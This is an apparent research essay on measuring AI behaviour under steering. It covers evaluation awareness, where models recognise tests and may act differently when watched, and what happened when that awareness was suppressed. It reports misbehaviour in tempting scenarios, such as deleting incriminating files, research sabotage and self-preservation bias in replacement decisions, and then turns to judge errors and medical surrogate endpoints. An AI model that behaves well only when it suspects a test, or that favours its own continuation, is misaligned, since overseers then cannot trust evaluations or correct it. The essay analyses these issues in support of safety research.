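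How often a model mentions being tested can also change when the tests stay the same. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* reports that such mentions roughly doubled between two versions of an open model that differed only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. According to *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, most open-weight models almost never mentioned testing in a set of scenarios about misbehaving agents. The paper attributes awareness more to how plausible the task was than to how realistic the scenario was. Removing instructions to reflect on its own thinking eliminated awareness even in capable models. A developer who made that edit might wrongly conclude that the scenario had become more realistic.

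### Looking for awareness inside the model

If mentions are unreliable, researchers could look for awareness in the activations. They often use a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from activations. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* used probes to judge how authentic test prompts look to a model.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared probe scores with mentions of being tested in six open-weight models. The probes could tell test prompts from real conversations, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. But across individual prompts, the correlation between probe score and mentions stayed below 0.19. This is probably partly because mentions varied so little, with at least 93.9% of each model's answers containing none.

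Steering four of the models toward the test side of the probe direction increased mentions of testing by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, even though the probe direction barely predicted those mentions. An intervention's effect on a variable therefore doesn't show that natural variation along the same direction explains that variable.

Probes for evaluation awareness are hard to check because researchers don't know when a model has recognized a test without saying so. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained a model to put a special symbol in its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated, without mentioning this in its reasoning. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the symbol appeared in 5.0% of answers normally and in 94.3% when the system prompt described the task as an evaluation. Ten probes and two other families of methods all failed to predict the symbol reliably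 from earlier activations, although the model relied on fairly obvious cues. A fall in a probe score is therefore weak evidence that unspoken awareness has fallen.

Another proposal, *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*, measures the probability that the model would write a sentence expressing awareness of being tested, whether or not it writes one. Like other token scores, this probability could reveal changes too small to affect the text. But the method works only if the sentence becomes more probable when the model recognizes a test, which may not happen in a model trained not to mention this awareness.

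### Removing the words

Even a perfect count of how often a model mentions testing would be a poor surrogate for behavior if those mentions had little effect on what the model does. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to use type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often in apparent tests than in apparent deployment. They resampled the models' reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of testing, but the gap in type hints between the two settings remained, at 7.0% in the main model and 65.3% in a smaller one.

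Mentions of being tested can also mean different things. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates reasoning that treats a request as a test of the model's ability from reasoning that treats it as a test of its boundaries. In one Qwen model, compliance with requests was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when the reasoning mentioned ability. Suppressing both kinds of reasoning could therefore raise compliance, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how common each kind is.

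*The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, an independent report, found that models refused prompts labeled as tests 7.5 to 13 percentage points more often than deployment-style prompts. The labels predicted refusal more reliably than mentions of testing in the reasoning trace did. But the two kinds of prompt may also differ in how harmful their requests are, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of evaluation awareness.

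### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic used steering to see whether a model's recognition that it is being tested affects its behavior. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's own report on the model, describes 100 scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by deleting incriminating files while nobody is logging changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing in over 80% of them and misbehaved in none.

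The researchers then steered the model away from 14 directions that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten came from a method that breaks activations into interpretable features, such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one describing a test and one describing an ordinary conversation.

Steering away from any of the 14 directions reduced mentions of testing. Misbehavior was at most 8% to 9%, and for most directions it was between 0% and 5%. Ten random features of the same size as the selected ones reduced mentions less and caused no misbehavior, so a strong disturbance alone probably doesn't explain the results. However, the random features weren't matched to the four prompt-pair vectors, because those varied in length. The highest misbehavior rate was also picked from 14 results, so chance may have inflated it, and 8 cases in 100 gives a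 95% interval of about 4% to 15%.

The effect varied with the test:

| Test | Mentions of testing before steering | Misbehavior before steering | Highest misbehavior under steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

If mentions measured how much awareness reduced misbehavior, research sabotage should have increased the most, but it increased by only one or a few cases out of 50. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40% of these scenarios, so awareness probably isn't the main reason for the newer model's better result.

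Steering would have to remove awareness completely and change nothing else for 8% to be the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave if it didn't recognize the test. Anthropic acknowledges that the vectors may combine awareness with ethical behavior, but considers this less likely because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad conduct. In one example, the steered model deleted the files without the reasoning that usually accompanies misbehavior, which could also mean that steering impaired its reasoning. The researchers excluded garbled answers, but they tuned the steering strength to get the largest visible effects without much damage.

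The evidence for prediction is weaker than the evidence for control. In unsteered runs of an earlier version, four of the features helped only slightly to predict which runs without spoken awareness would go wrong. In a later assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentioned testing significantly more often than earlier models did, but that awareness had so far affected behavior only modestly.

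### When suppressing awareness didn't raise the bias

*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* had earlier steered open-weight models toward and away from test awareness. Donnelly and colleagues note that the effects on safety varied in size and direction between models. A study of self-preservation also found no simple pattern.

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models whether a company should replace its current AI system with another that scored slightly better on average. Each model judged the same scores twice, once as the current system and once as the proposed replacement. The bias score is the share of cases in which the model recommended keeping the current system when playing that system, but recommended the replacement when playing the replacement.

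If models were hiding this bias because they recognized a test, suppressing awareness should increase the score. The researchers tried steering in both directions:

| Model | Awareness suppressed | Unsteered | Awareness increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 49B | 56.2% | 56.7% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 22.4% | 33.2% | 27.0% |

Suppressing evaluation awareness didn't increase the bias in either model. Migliarini and colleagues take this as a sign that awareness wasn't distorting their measurements. But a keyword search found awareness in only 0.8% of Nemotron's unsteered outputs and 0.7% after suppression. There may have been little awareness to suppress, or the search may have missed most of it. The result is weak evidence about models that recognize tests more often.

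Increasing awareness lowered Nemotron's bias by 16.8 points, so a model that rarely recognizes a test could still behave differently when it does recognize one. Mentions of being tested probably weren't responsible for the whole drop. Keyword matches rose by only 4.4 points, and each case involves two answers. Even if every extra match had occurred in a different case and removed the bias there, that would account for only about 9 of the 16.8 points. The rest could come from unspoken awareness, mentions that the keyword search missed, or a direct effect of the intervention on the answers.

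Steering Qwen in either direction lowered its score, which might be due to general disruption. The drops may also be noise, because the score had a standard deviation of 14.9 points across unsteered runs.

These results are compatible with Anthropic's, because the models, behaviors and starting levels of awareness all differ, and suppressing awareness can change a behavior only if awareness was affecting it.

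### Overlap with refusal

A steering vector for awareness may point partly along a direction that controls refusal. Suppose the overlap is 0.2, where 0 is none and 1 is complete. Subtracting the vector at a strength of 10 then also moves the activation 2 units away from refusal. If each unit lowers the refusal rate by 5 percentage points, refusals fall by 10 points even if awareness has no influence on them. A researcher who saw both awareness and refusals fall might wrongly conclude that the drop in awareness caused the drop in refusals.

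Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, looked for such an overlap in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. They identified the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mention testing and the rest of the model's reasoning, then fixed each neuron at its average value from the other sentences. With 5,000 neurons fixed, mentions of testing almost disappeared, while fixing random neurons had little effect.

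On one set of harmful tasks, fixing 1,000 neurons greatly reduced mentions of evaluation but left the refusal rate about the same. As the researchers fixed more neurons, refusals kept falling even though hardly any mentions remained.

A further analysis covered only questions on which the model never mentioned testing, with or without the intervention. Holding 30,000 of the selected neurons fixed lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%, while doing the same to random neurons lowered it to 54.5%. Removing mentions of testing can't explain the drop, because the model's original responses to these questions contained none.

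To isolate the overlap, Feng and colleagues repeated the intervention without changing the part of each layer's output along the refusal direction. If $\Delta$ is the change the intervention makes to that output, and $\hat r$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, the new change is

$$\Delta' = \Delta - (\Delta \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$$

Mentions stayed just as rare, but about half of the lost refusals returned. On 440 questions, each run three times, they divided the fall in refusals as follows:

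| Route | Share of the fall in refusals |
|---|---|
| Missing mentions of testing | 4–10% |
| Change along the refusal direction | 48–57% |
| Other internal changes, including unspoken awareness | 39–47% |

The share for missing mentions is an upper limit, and its confidence interval includes zero. So in this model, the number of mentions is a poor surrogate for the intervention's effect on refusal.

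The share for the refusal direction is harder to interpret. Some neurons may support refusal for reasons unrelated to testing, which would be a direct effect that does not pass through awareness. But recognizing a test might cause refusal by activating neurons that write to the refusal direction, in which case this share would be part of the awareness effect. Preserving the refusal component shows where the effect passes through the network, but not what activated the neurons.

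The probe results don't settle this either. Before the model had written any reasoning, fixing 30,000 selected neurons lowered the probe score for unspoken awareness by 1.98, but fixing random neurons lowered it by 1.07. More than half of the drop may therefore not be specific to the selected neurons.

### How to rule out a direct path

As with the refusal score, researchers would have to steer while holding awareness fixed.

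To test the role of spoken awareness, researchers can write "this looks like a test" into the model's reasoning and keep it there while steering, or delete the sentence without steering. If refusals fall only when the sentence is gone, its removal explains the drop. If refusals fall under steering while the sentence is still there, steering lowers them in some other way.

To account for unspoken awareness, researchers can steer on requests that the model already treats as real. There is then no awareness to suppress, so any fall in refusals must come from a direct path between steering and refusal. Such requests are hard to find because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it, and probes are unreliable. The model that Donnelly and colleagues trained would be a good place to start, because its symbol gives a separate indication of what it believes. Researchers could keep only the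 harmful requests on which the symbol is absent both with and without steering, then compare refusals.

Researchers should also change awareness without editing the activations directly. Migliarini and colleagues did this by adding "This is an evaluation" to the prompt. The bias score fell by 13.5 points in the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B but rose by 2.1 points in the version without reasoning. A prompt may also have side effects, but they are unlikely to match those of a steering vector. If both methods change awareness by similar amounts and have similar effects on behavior, it is less plausible that the steering vector affected behavior directly rather than through awareness.

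The steering experiment would still be useful if it revealed a direct path from steering to behavior. Suppose steering lowers refusals by 10 points on test prompts and by 6 points on requests the model already treats as real. If the direct path is equally strong in both settings, about 4 of the 10 points come from the change in awareness.

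## Errors in measuring the behavior itself

Refusal rates like those in the evaluation awareness experiments depend on a judge's labels. A label is much closer to the behavior than a logit is, but it is still a stand-in. Judges make mistakes, and an intervention can change how often they do. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), researchers mostly check whether the verdicts of language model judges look plausible, rather than rigorously validating the judges as measuring instruments.

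### How a judge's errors distort an effect

Suppose a judge looks for refusals. Its sensitivity $q$ is the share of real refusals that it labels as refusals. Its false-positive rate $f$ is the share of other answers that it wrongly labels as refusals. If a share $p$ of the answers are really refusals, the measured rate is

$$m = q\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

If $q$ and $f$ are the same with and without the intervention, the measured effect is

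$$m_1 - m_0 = (q - f)(p_1 - p_0)$$

Errors of this kind shrink the effect but preserve its direction, provided the judge does better than guessing ($q > f$). With 90% sensitivity and a 2% false-positive rate, a real rise in refusals from 40% to 60% appears as a rise from 37.2% to 54.8%, or 17.6 points instead of 20.

Now suppose that the steered model often refuses in odd or garbled ways, so the judge's sensitivity drops to 50% on steered text.

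| | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Real refusals | 40% | 60% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 2% |
| Refusals the judge catches | 36.0% | 30.0% |
| Other answers it labels as refusals | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Measured refusal rate | 37.2% | 30.8% |

The true refusal rate rises by 20 points, but the measured rate falls by 6.4 points. The measured change has the wrong sign whenever the sensitivity on steered text is below about 61%. Adding more prompts would reduce random error but would not correct this bias.

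Small effects are more easily reversed by differences in the judge's error rates. In an example from Schultzberg, who studies when offline scores can replace user tests, a new version of a product raises the share of good outputs by 2 points, to 65%. The judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. If its sensitivity is 3 points lower for the new version's outputs, the improvement is measured as a decline of 0.25 points. If we knew only that neither error rate differed by more than 3 points between versions, that measured decline would be consistent with any true effect from −3.8 to +3.2 points.

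Judge errors also affect comparisons across many interventions. Schultzberg shows that if a judge's accuracy varies between interventions for reasons unrelated to their effects, the relationship between surrogate and target looks weaker than it is. If its accuracy depends on the type of intervention, the relationship can look weaker or stronger. Schultzberg's judge measures the surrogate, but the same reasoning applies when a judge measures the target. Judge errors could therefore explain part of the poor match between option scores and free-form answers.

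### A keyword rule that fails under strong steering

*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that sensitivity can collapse in practice. The researchers wanted to know how strongly they had to steer each of many internal features to raise a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. A keyword rule labeled an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI".

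Khan and colleagues compared this rule for detecting refusals with a second judge on 160 answers, spread over eight steering strengths. Half the answers at each strength were refusals. The rule labeled 47 answers as refusals, and the second judge agreed on 46 of them, a precision of 97.9%. But the rule missed 34 of the 80 refusals, so its sensitivity (which they call recall) was only 57.5%. Checking only the answers the rule flagged would not have revealed these misses.

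The two judges agreed on 78% of all the answers, but on only 60% at a steering coefficient of 10 and 50% at 20, the strongest setting. The rule produced only one false positive in the entire sample, so nearly all the disagreements must be refusals it missed. With 20 answers per strength, it can have detected at most one of the ten refusals at the strongest setting. It detected two or three of ten at a coefficient of 10, and about 72% at the six weaker settings combined. If the true refusal rate rose from 40% to 60% while the rule's sensitivity fell from 72% to 10%, the refusal rate measured by the rule would fall from about 30% to under 7%.

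Some of the missed refusals were coherent but unusually phrased, such as a reply objecting to a harmful stereotype without saying "I cannot". Under strong steering, the model also produced repetitive text, which usually contains none of the listed phrases. The rule counts such text as a non-refusal, whether or not the model would otherwise have refused. The second judge can also be wrong about such text, so these figures measure disagreement, not necessarily error. The sample is also small, at twenty answers per setting.

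Khan and colleagues conclude that the relationship they found between a feature's geometry and how easily it can be steered is probably stronger than reported, because the rule undercounts refusals. That would be reasonable if the rule missed the same share of refusals at every steering strength. But if it misses more at high strengths, it is most likely to hide the effects of features that need strong steering, which could distort the comparison between features unpredictably. The researchers removed very short, repetitive or improbable answers before calculating refusal rates, which should reduce the problem.

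### Broken text and language model judges

A language model judge doesn't depend on a list of phrases, but broken text can mislead it too. Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, steered Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, away from refusal on 100 harmful requests. A judge labeled each answer as a refusal, compliance or off-topic, and the researchers separately recorded whether the text was degenerate. These are the results for one of their best vectors:

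| Steering strength | Judged compliant | Degenerate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | not given |
| 4 | 39% | 0% |
| 6 | 80% | 1% |
| 8 | 88% | 18% |
| 10 | 77% | 78% |
| 12 | 33% | 100% |

Up to a steering strength of 6, the answers counted in the compliance rate were readable. At 12, all the answers were degenerate, but the judge still labeled a third of them compliant. From the compliance rates alone, we might conclude that very strong steering makes the model safer again.

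Bodin and colleagues also steered toward refusal on 100 harmless requests. At the highest strength, the judge labeled all 100 answers as refusals for each of two vectors, but 94 answers were degenerate with one vector and 6 with the other. These labels aren't necessarily wrong, since text that repeats an apology endlessly is arguably a refusal, but they don't distinguish a model that declines politely from one that has stopped working. Khan and colleagues' keyword rule tended to miss refusals in broken text, while this judge labeled a lot of broken text as refusals. Replacing a keyword rule with a judge like this one could therefore turn an undercount of refusals into an overcount.

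Intervening on a model often damages the text it produces. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 ways of making two Gemma models express a chosen concept, including prompting and fine-tuning as baselines. For methods with an adjustable strength, side effects generally increased as the concept became more prominent. The combined measure of side effects included tests of knowledge, mathematics and safety. A language model judge also scored three properties of the text from 0 to 2. The changes below are for the smaller model.

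| Method | Gain in target concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| A-PSR, a learned form of steering | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Average-difference vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| The same vector on prompts in four other languages | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

Steering with the average-difference vector, which most of the steering experiments discussed so far used, reduced fluency almost as much as it increased expression of the target concept. On prompts in other languages, it increased expression of the concept equally well but reduced fluency about twice as much. A judge that works well on one set of steered answers may therefore have to score much less fluent text when only the prompts change.

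Fluency scores also contain errors. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two language model judges rated summaries on four criteria. Their agreement with experts, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was between 0.48 and 0.64 for three of the criteria but −0.42 and −0.11 for fluency. Crowd workers' agreement with experts on fluency was also negative, at −0.39. The instructions may partly explain this, because they asked for text without formatting problems and all the summaries were in lowercase. Endless repetition is probably easier to recognize than small differences in fluency, but a judge could still miss mild damage.

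### What agreement between judges shows

Guérand and Nguyen (2026), in *Topological Steering*, used three judges to measure how often a Llama model gave harmful answers with and without steering.

| Judge | Unsteered | Steered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 51.0% | 69.2% | +18.3 points |
| HarmBench classifier | 1.0% | 2.9% | +1.9 points |
| Absence of refusal phrases | 2.9% | 3.8% | +1.0 point |

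Whether steering appears to have a large effect depends on the judge. If all three judges were equally accurate with and without steering, each would understate the effect, and the true rise would be at least 18 points. The HarmBench classifier shows a rise of only 1.9 points, so its sensitivity could then exceed its false-positive rate by no more than about 10 points. If the gap between those two rates is larger, steering must have changed at least one judge's error rates, or the judges must disagree about what counts as harmful. The table isn't enough to determine which explanation is correct. Guérand and Nguyen note that phrase matching can err in both directions, because a safe refusal may use none of the listed phrases and a harmful answer may begin with a disclaimer.

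Language model judges can also agree with each other and be wrong. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) had a language model score answers for 67 behaviors. A judge from a different model family rescored some of them, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.93. One of the researchers then rated examples of 15 behaviors without seeing the judge's scores. The rank correlation between the researcher's ratings and the judge's scores ranged from 0.30 to 1.00, and only four behaviors reached the team's passing mark of 0.70. This is weak evidence about any one behavior, because each of these correlations uses only 20 examples and a language model drafted the human ratings before the researcher corrected them. But it suggests that two language models can misunderstand a behavior in the same way, and that a person would notice the mistake.

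A high overall match with human labels is better evidence that a judge is accurate, though it may not apply to the strongest steering. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), a judge of false refusals matched human labels on 248 of 250 randomly chosen answers, so a high error rate is unlikely for typical answers in that study. But if only ten of the 250 answers had come from the strongest setting, both mismatches could have been among them, which would be a 20% error rate at that setting.

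### Human labels from both conditions

Researchers can correct a measured rate if they know the judge's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to estimate these from a sample with human labels and substitute them into

$$p = \frac{m - f}{q - f}$$

For the steered answers in the worked example, this gives (30.8 − 2) / (50 − 2) = 60%, which is correct. But the labeled sample has to include steered answers. If the researchers had labeled only unsteered answers and assumed the same 90% sensitivity for both, they would have estimated a steered rate of 32.7% and an apparent fall of 7.3 points, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected fall of 6.4 points.

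This happened with real data in Fiedler (2026), *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Two judges graded Gemma 3's and Qwen 2.5's answers to biology questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
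| No correction | −12.7 points | −11.5 points |
| Same error rates assumed for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| Human labels, adjusted using the judge | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but left 95% intervals too wide to be useful. The method in the last row starts from the average human label and uses the judge only to refine it. Its estimate of the gap had the right direction but was much too large. Fiedler compared two models rather than steered and unsteered runs of one model, but strong steering can also make a model write very differently.

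The correction is imprecise because it divides by $q - f$, which is small for a poor judge. In the worked example, suppose people label about 170 steered answers, and 100 of them are refusals. The estimated sensitivity is then 50% plus or minus 10 points, and the corrected refusal rate could be from about 50% to 75%. Counting refusals among the 170 human labels would give a narrower range, from about 53% to 67%. When steering badly damages a judge's accuracy, the human labels alone may give a more precise estimate than the corrected judge.

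Researchers may also need new labels for every steering vector and strength. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a correction that allows a judge's accuracy to vary across kinds of output. In steering experiments, the correction could use separate error rates for fluent and damaged text. Researchers could reuse these rates for a new vector if the judge's errors depended only on the kind of text, which they would need to check. People may also disagree about whether a garbled answer is a refusal, and more labels won't settle that because it depends on how refusal is defined.

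### Blinding, broken text and missing answers

Researchers can blind judges to which answers come from steered runs, as Raj did. This prevents a judge from favoring the expected result, which matters most for human raters. Blinding doesn't prevent errors caused by the text itself. Khan and colleagues' keyword rule had no information about the steering strength but still missed almost every refusal at the strongest setting. Blinding also can't hide the style of the text, and Schultzberg cites evidence that language models favor their own writing. A model judge may therefore become harsher or more lenient if steering makes the text less like its own.

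A separate category for broken text deals with the problem more directly, because the judge no longer has to label a meaningless answer as refusal or compliance. Bodin and colleagues count a vector as successful on a prompt only if it changes the answer as intended without making it degenerate. They also reject any strength at which more than 10% of answers are degenerate, which rules out strengths of 8, 10 and 12 in the compliance table above. Deciding which answers are broken still takes judgment. Automatic checks for repetition can miss fluent nonsense, and an answer classed as broken can still contain dangerous instructions.

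Ong and colleagues avoid most broken text by steering only at strengths that pass a test of text quality. This makes their labels easier to trust, but their conclusions apply only to fairly mild steering.

Removing broken answers creates the same selection problem as Raj's exclusions, so researchers need to report how many they removed. Khan and colleagues' filter removed about 24% of the answers at one layer. Bodin and colleagues report the share of prompts on which the text degenerated before the answer changed as intended. For Tülu, the share ranged from 1% with their best vector to 54% with a vector built from the letters of multiple-choice answers.

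Readers who know how many answers were excluded can calculate how much the exclusions could change the result. Suppose the refusal rate is 40% without steering, and that of 100 steered answers, 24 are broken and 38 of the other 76 are refusals. The refusal rate among readable answers is 50%, so steering seems to increase refusals. But the rate among all 100 answers is 38% if none of the broken ones count as refusals and 62% if they all do. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a 2-point fall to a 22-point rise. The gap between these limits always equals the share of answers excluded, so excluding 2% would add only 2 points of uncertainty.

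## Choosing and reporting an outcome measure

Judging full answers reliably can take hundreds of human labels for every steering strength, so researchers will keep using surrogates. Medical researchers have the same incentive, and their regulators and funders have developed rules for how far to trust a surrogate and what to do when the evidence is incomplete.

### Three levels of evidence

Health technology assessment is the process by which health systems decide whether a treatment is worth paying for. Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues (2025), in *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*, describe a widely accepted framework for it, which sorts the evidence for a surrogate into three levels:

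- Level 3, the weakest, is a plausible mechanism that links the surrogate to the outcome.
- Level 2 is an association between the surrogate and the outcome across patients.
- Level 1 is evidence from randomized trials that treatment effects on the surrogate go with treatment effects on the outcome.

Their main example is the rate at which the kidneys lose filtering capacity. The mechanism is clear because nobody reaches kidney failure without losing that capacity. Across 66 trials, treatment effects on the three-year rate of loss predicted effects on kidney failure and severe loss of function, with a trial-level R-squared of 0.97. On average, treatments that didn't slow the loss had little effect on those outcomes.

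Evidence counts as level 1 only for the disease, class of treatment and comparison it came from. For example, LDL cholesterol seems to predict deaths from heart disease less well with fibrates than with statins.

A first-token logit reaches level 3 easily, because the model generates its words from its logits. Correlations between logits and answers across prompts are level 2. Level 1 requires measuring the effects of many interventions on both the logit and the answer. Across Gao and colleagues' six steering vectors, the correlation between these effects was near zero, but the interval was too wide to establish whether they are related.

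The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* defines a candidate surrogate as one still under evaluation, a "reasonably likely" surrogate as one with a strong rationale but too little clinical data, and a validated surrogate as one with a clear mechanism and strong clinical evidence that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit. Under the statute quoted in FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*, a surrogate "known to predict" benefit can support traditional approval, while a reasonably likely one can support only accelerated approval.

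By these definitions, an option score is a candidate surrogate for sycophancy in written answers. A first-token score might count as a reasonably likely surrogate if the first token largely determines what kind of answer follows, as it did for the Llama model that either wrote out its reasoning or started with a number. The steering results from Raj, from Gao and colleagues, and from Im and Li fall well short of validating either score.

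### Using a surrogate provisionally

The FDA's accelerated approval lets patients with serious diseases get a drug based on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit, but the manufacturer must then run a confirmatory trial. Waiting for full evidence also has drawbacks. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life across 911,000 patients by 2022.

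The weak point has been the confirmatory trial. Half of the accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2021 became full approvals, after a median of 3.2 years. In 2022, federal investigators found that 104 drugs had unfinished trials, and that the trials for 35 of them had missed their original completion dates. Congress then gave the FDA power to require that the trial be underway before approval. The FDA considers a trial underway if it has a realistic completion date, shows progress toward it and has begun enrolling patients. Companies must also report progress every 180 days, and the drug's label must describe the uncertainty about its benefits.

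Even a completed trial doesn't help if nobody acts on the result. *Here's How FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway Has Evolved Since '24* (Anbil, 2026) describes what happened with Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The FDA approved it in 2023 because it raised levels of a protein. The confirmatory trial missed its primary endpoint, but in 2024 the FDA granted full approval and extended it to more patients, against the advice of its own reviewers. The FDA withdrew approval for patients who can no longer walk after two of them died of liver failure.

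Interpretability researchers could adopt the same arrangement voluntarily. If they infer behavior from logits, they would state in the abstract that the behavioral effect is unconfirmed. Before publishing, they would fix the prompts, judge and sample size for the full answers, start generating those answers, and name the result that would make them withdraw the claim. For short answers, confirmation takes days instead of years, so it's often simpler to finish it before publishing. Provisional use makes more sense when the target is expensive to measure, such as behavior over a long task or ratings from human experts.

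### What to write down before the experiment

When it isn't required, researchers often don't follow up a surrogate result by testing the target outcome. In *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) cite a survey of heart trials in leading journals. Only 27% of the trials with a surrogate as the primary outcome led to a trial of the target outcome.

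SPIRIT-Surrogate is a checklist for the protocols of clinical trials that use a surrogate outcome. Eight of its nine items also apply to experiments on language models, and the other covers telling participants about the surrogate.

| What a trial protocol states | What a steering researcher would state |
|---|---|
| That the primary outcome is a surrogate, and for what | Option logits replace agreement in written answers |
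| Why the researchers use a surrogate | There are too many vectors to generate answers for all of them |
| Which other surrogates they considered | Probability, KL divergence or stated confidence, and why they rejected each |
| Evidence that the surrogate is valid in this setting | Results for similar interventions, models and behaviors, or a statement that there are none |
| Whether the sample size rests on a surrogate effect large enough to predict a benefit | The smallest logit change that predicts a change in answers |
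| Plans to verify the result on the target | How many full answers they will generate, and when |
| Whether the trial can detect harms | Which kinds of damage the logits can't reveal |
| Whether others will get data on both outcomes | Release of the logits and the answers for every prompt |

The item about other surrogates helps prevent cherry-picking. Without it, a researcher who calculates a logit difference, a probability and a KL divergence could report only the one that changed most.

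Manyara and colleagues advise calculating how many patients a trial would need for each outcome, the surrogate and the target. If the target requires no more patients than the surrogate, researchers need a good reason to use the surrogate.

They also recommend recording the target outcome even when the trial is too small to measure it precisely. In the BELLINI trial, the drug venetoclax improved the primary outcome, which was how long patients with multiple myeloma lived without their cancer progressing. The investigators also recorded deaths, found more among patients taking the drug, and ended the trial early. Researchers who collect a small sample of full answers alongside the logits could detect a large harm in the same way.

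### The five parts of an estimand

FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) calls an estimand "a precise description of the treatment effect". *The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024) lists the five parts of an estimand and illustrates them with FLO-ELA, a trial of two ways to manage fluids during emergency bowel surgery.

| Part | Surgery trial | Steering experiment |
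|---|---|---|
| Population | Patients aged 50 or over who would have surgery in either group | Factual questions on which the user states a false belief |
| Treatment conditions | Fluids guided by a heart monitor, or usual care | A vector at a stated layer, position and coefficient, or no vector |
| Endpoint | Days alive and out of hospital within 90 days | Whether the written answer endorses the false belief or is unreadable |
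| Summary measure | Ratio of the two averages | Difference in percentage points |
| Intercurrent events | Cancelled surgery, or staff not following the monitor | Text that breaks down under steering |

The description of the treatment conditions should also specify whether the intervention fixes an activation or shifts it. Joshi and colleagues use different notation for the two.

Intercurrent events happen after treatment starts and affect what the outcome means or whether it exists. In the FLO-ELA trial, doctors sometimes cancel the surgery after a patient has joined. Neither way of managing fluids can help such a patient, so including them would pull the measured effect toward zero. Death is a more serious problem because a patient's symptoms can't be scored after it.

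Broken text is the closest equivalent in a steered model, since a meaningless answer neither endorses nor rejects the user's belief. Suppose a model endorses 40 of 100 false beliefs without steering. With steering, 20 of its answers are broken, and 24 of the other 80 endorse the belief.

- If the researcher drops the broken answers, the rate falls from 40% to 30%.
- If broken answers count as failures, the failure rate rises from 40% to 44%.
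- If the researcher uses only the 80 prompts that gave readable answers both times, and the unsteered model had endorsed 26 of those beliefs, the rate falls from 32.5% to 30%.

Dropping the broken answers compares two different sets of prompts, so the fall of 10 points isn't the effect of steering on either set. The other two results are valid, but they measure different things. Counting broken answers as failures is better for deciding whether to use the vector, because a user would get the broken answers too. Using the same 80 prompts is better for learning whether the vector changes the model's opinions when it can still express them. If a judge times out, however, the answer exists and only its label is missing, so the researcher can run the judge again.

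### A plan for a vector against sycophancy

Suppose researchers have 200 candidate vectors for making a model less sycophantic, from several layers and sets of training prompts. The figures in this plan are invented for illustration.

They first write down the claim they hope to make, which is that the chosen vector reduces endorsement of users' false beliefs in written answers by at least 10 percentage points and reduces agreement with true beliefs by no more than 5 points.

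The condition about true beliefs determines which prompts to include. Each fact appears in two versions, one from a user who is wrong about it and one from a user who is right. Without the second version, a vector that makes the model contradict every user would look like a success.

| | Agrees when the user is wrong | Agrees when the user is right | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40% | 90% | 75% |
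| Vector A | 25% | 89% | 82% |
| Vector B | 25% | 70% | 72.5% |

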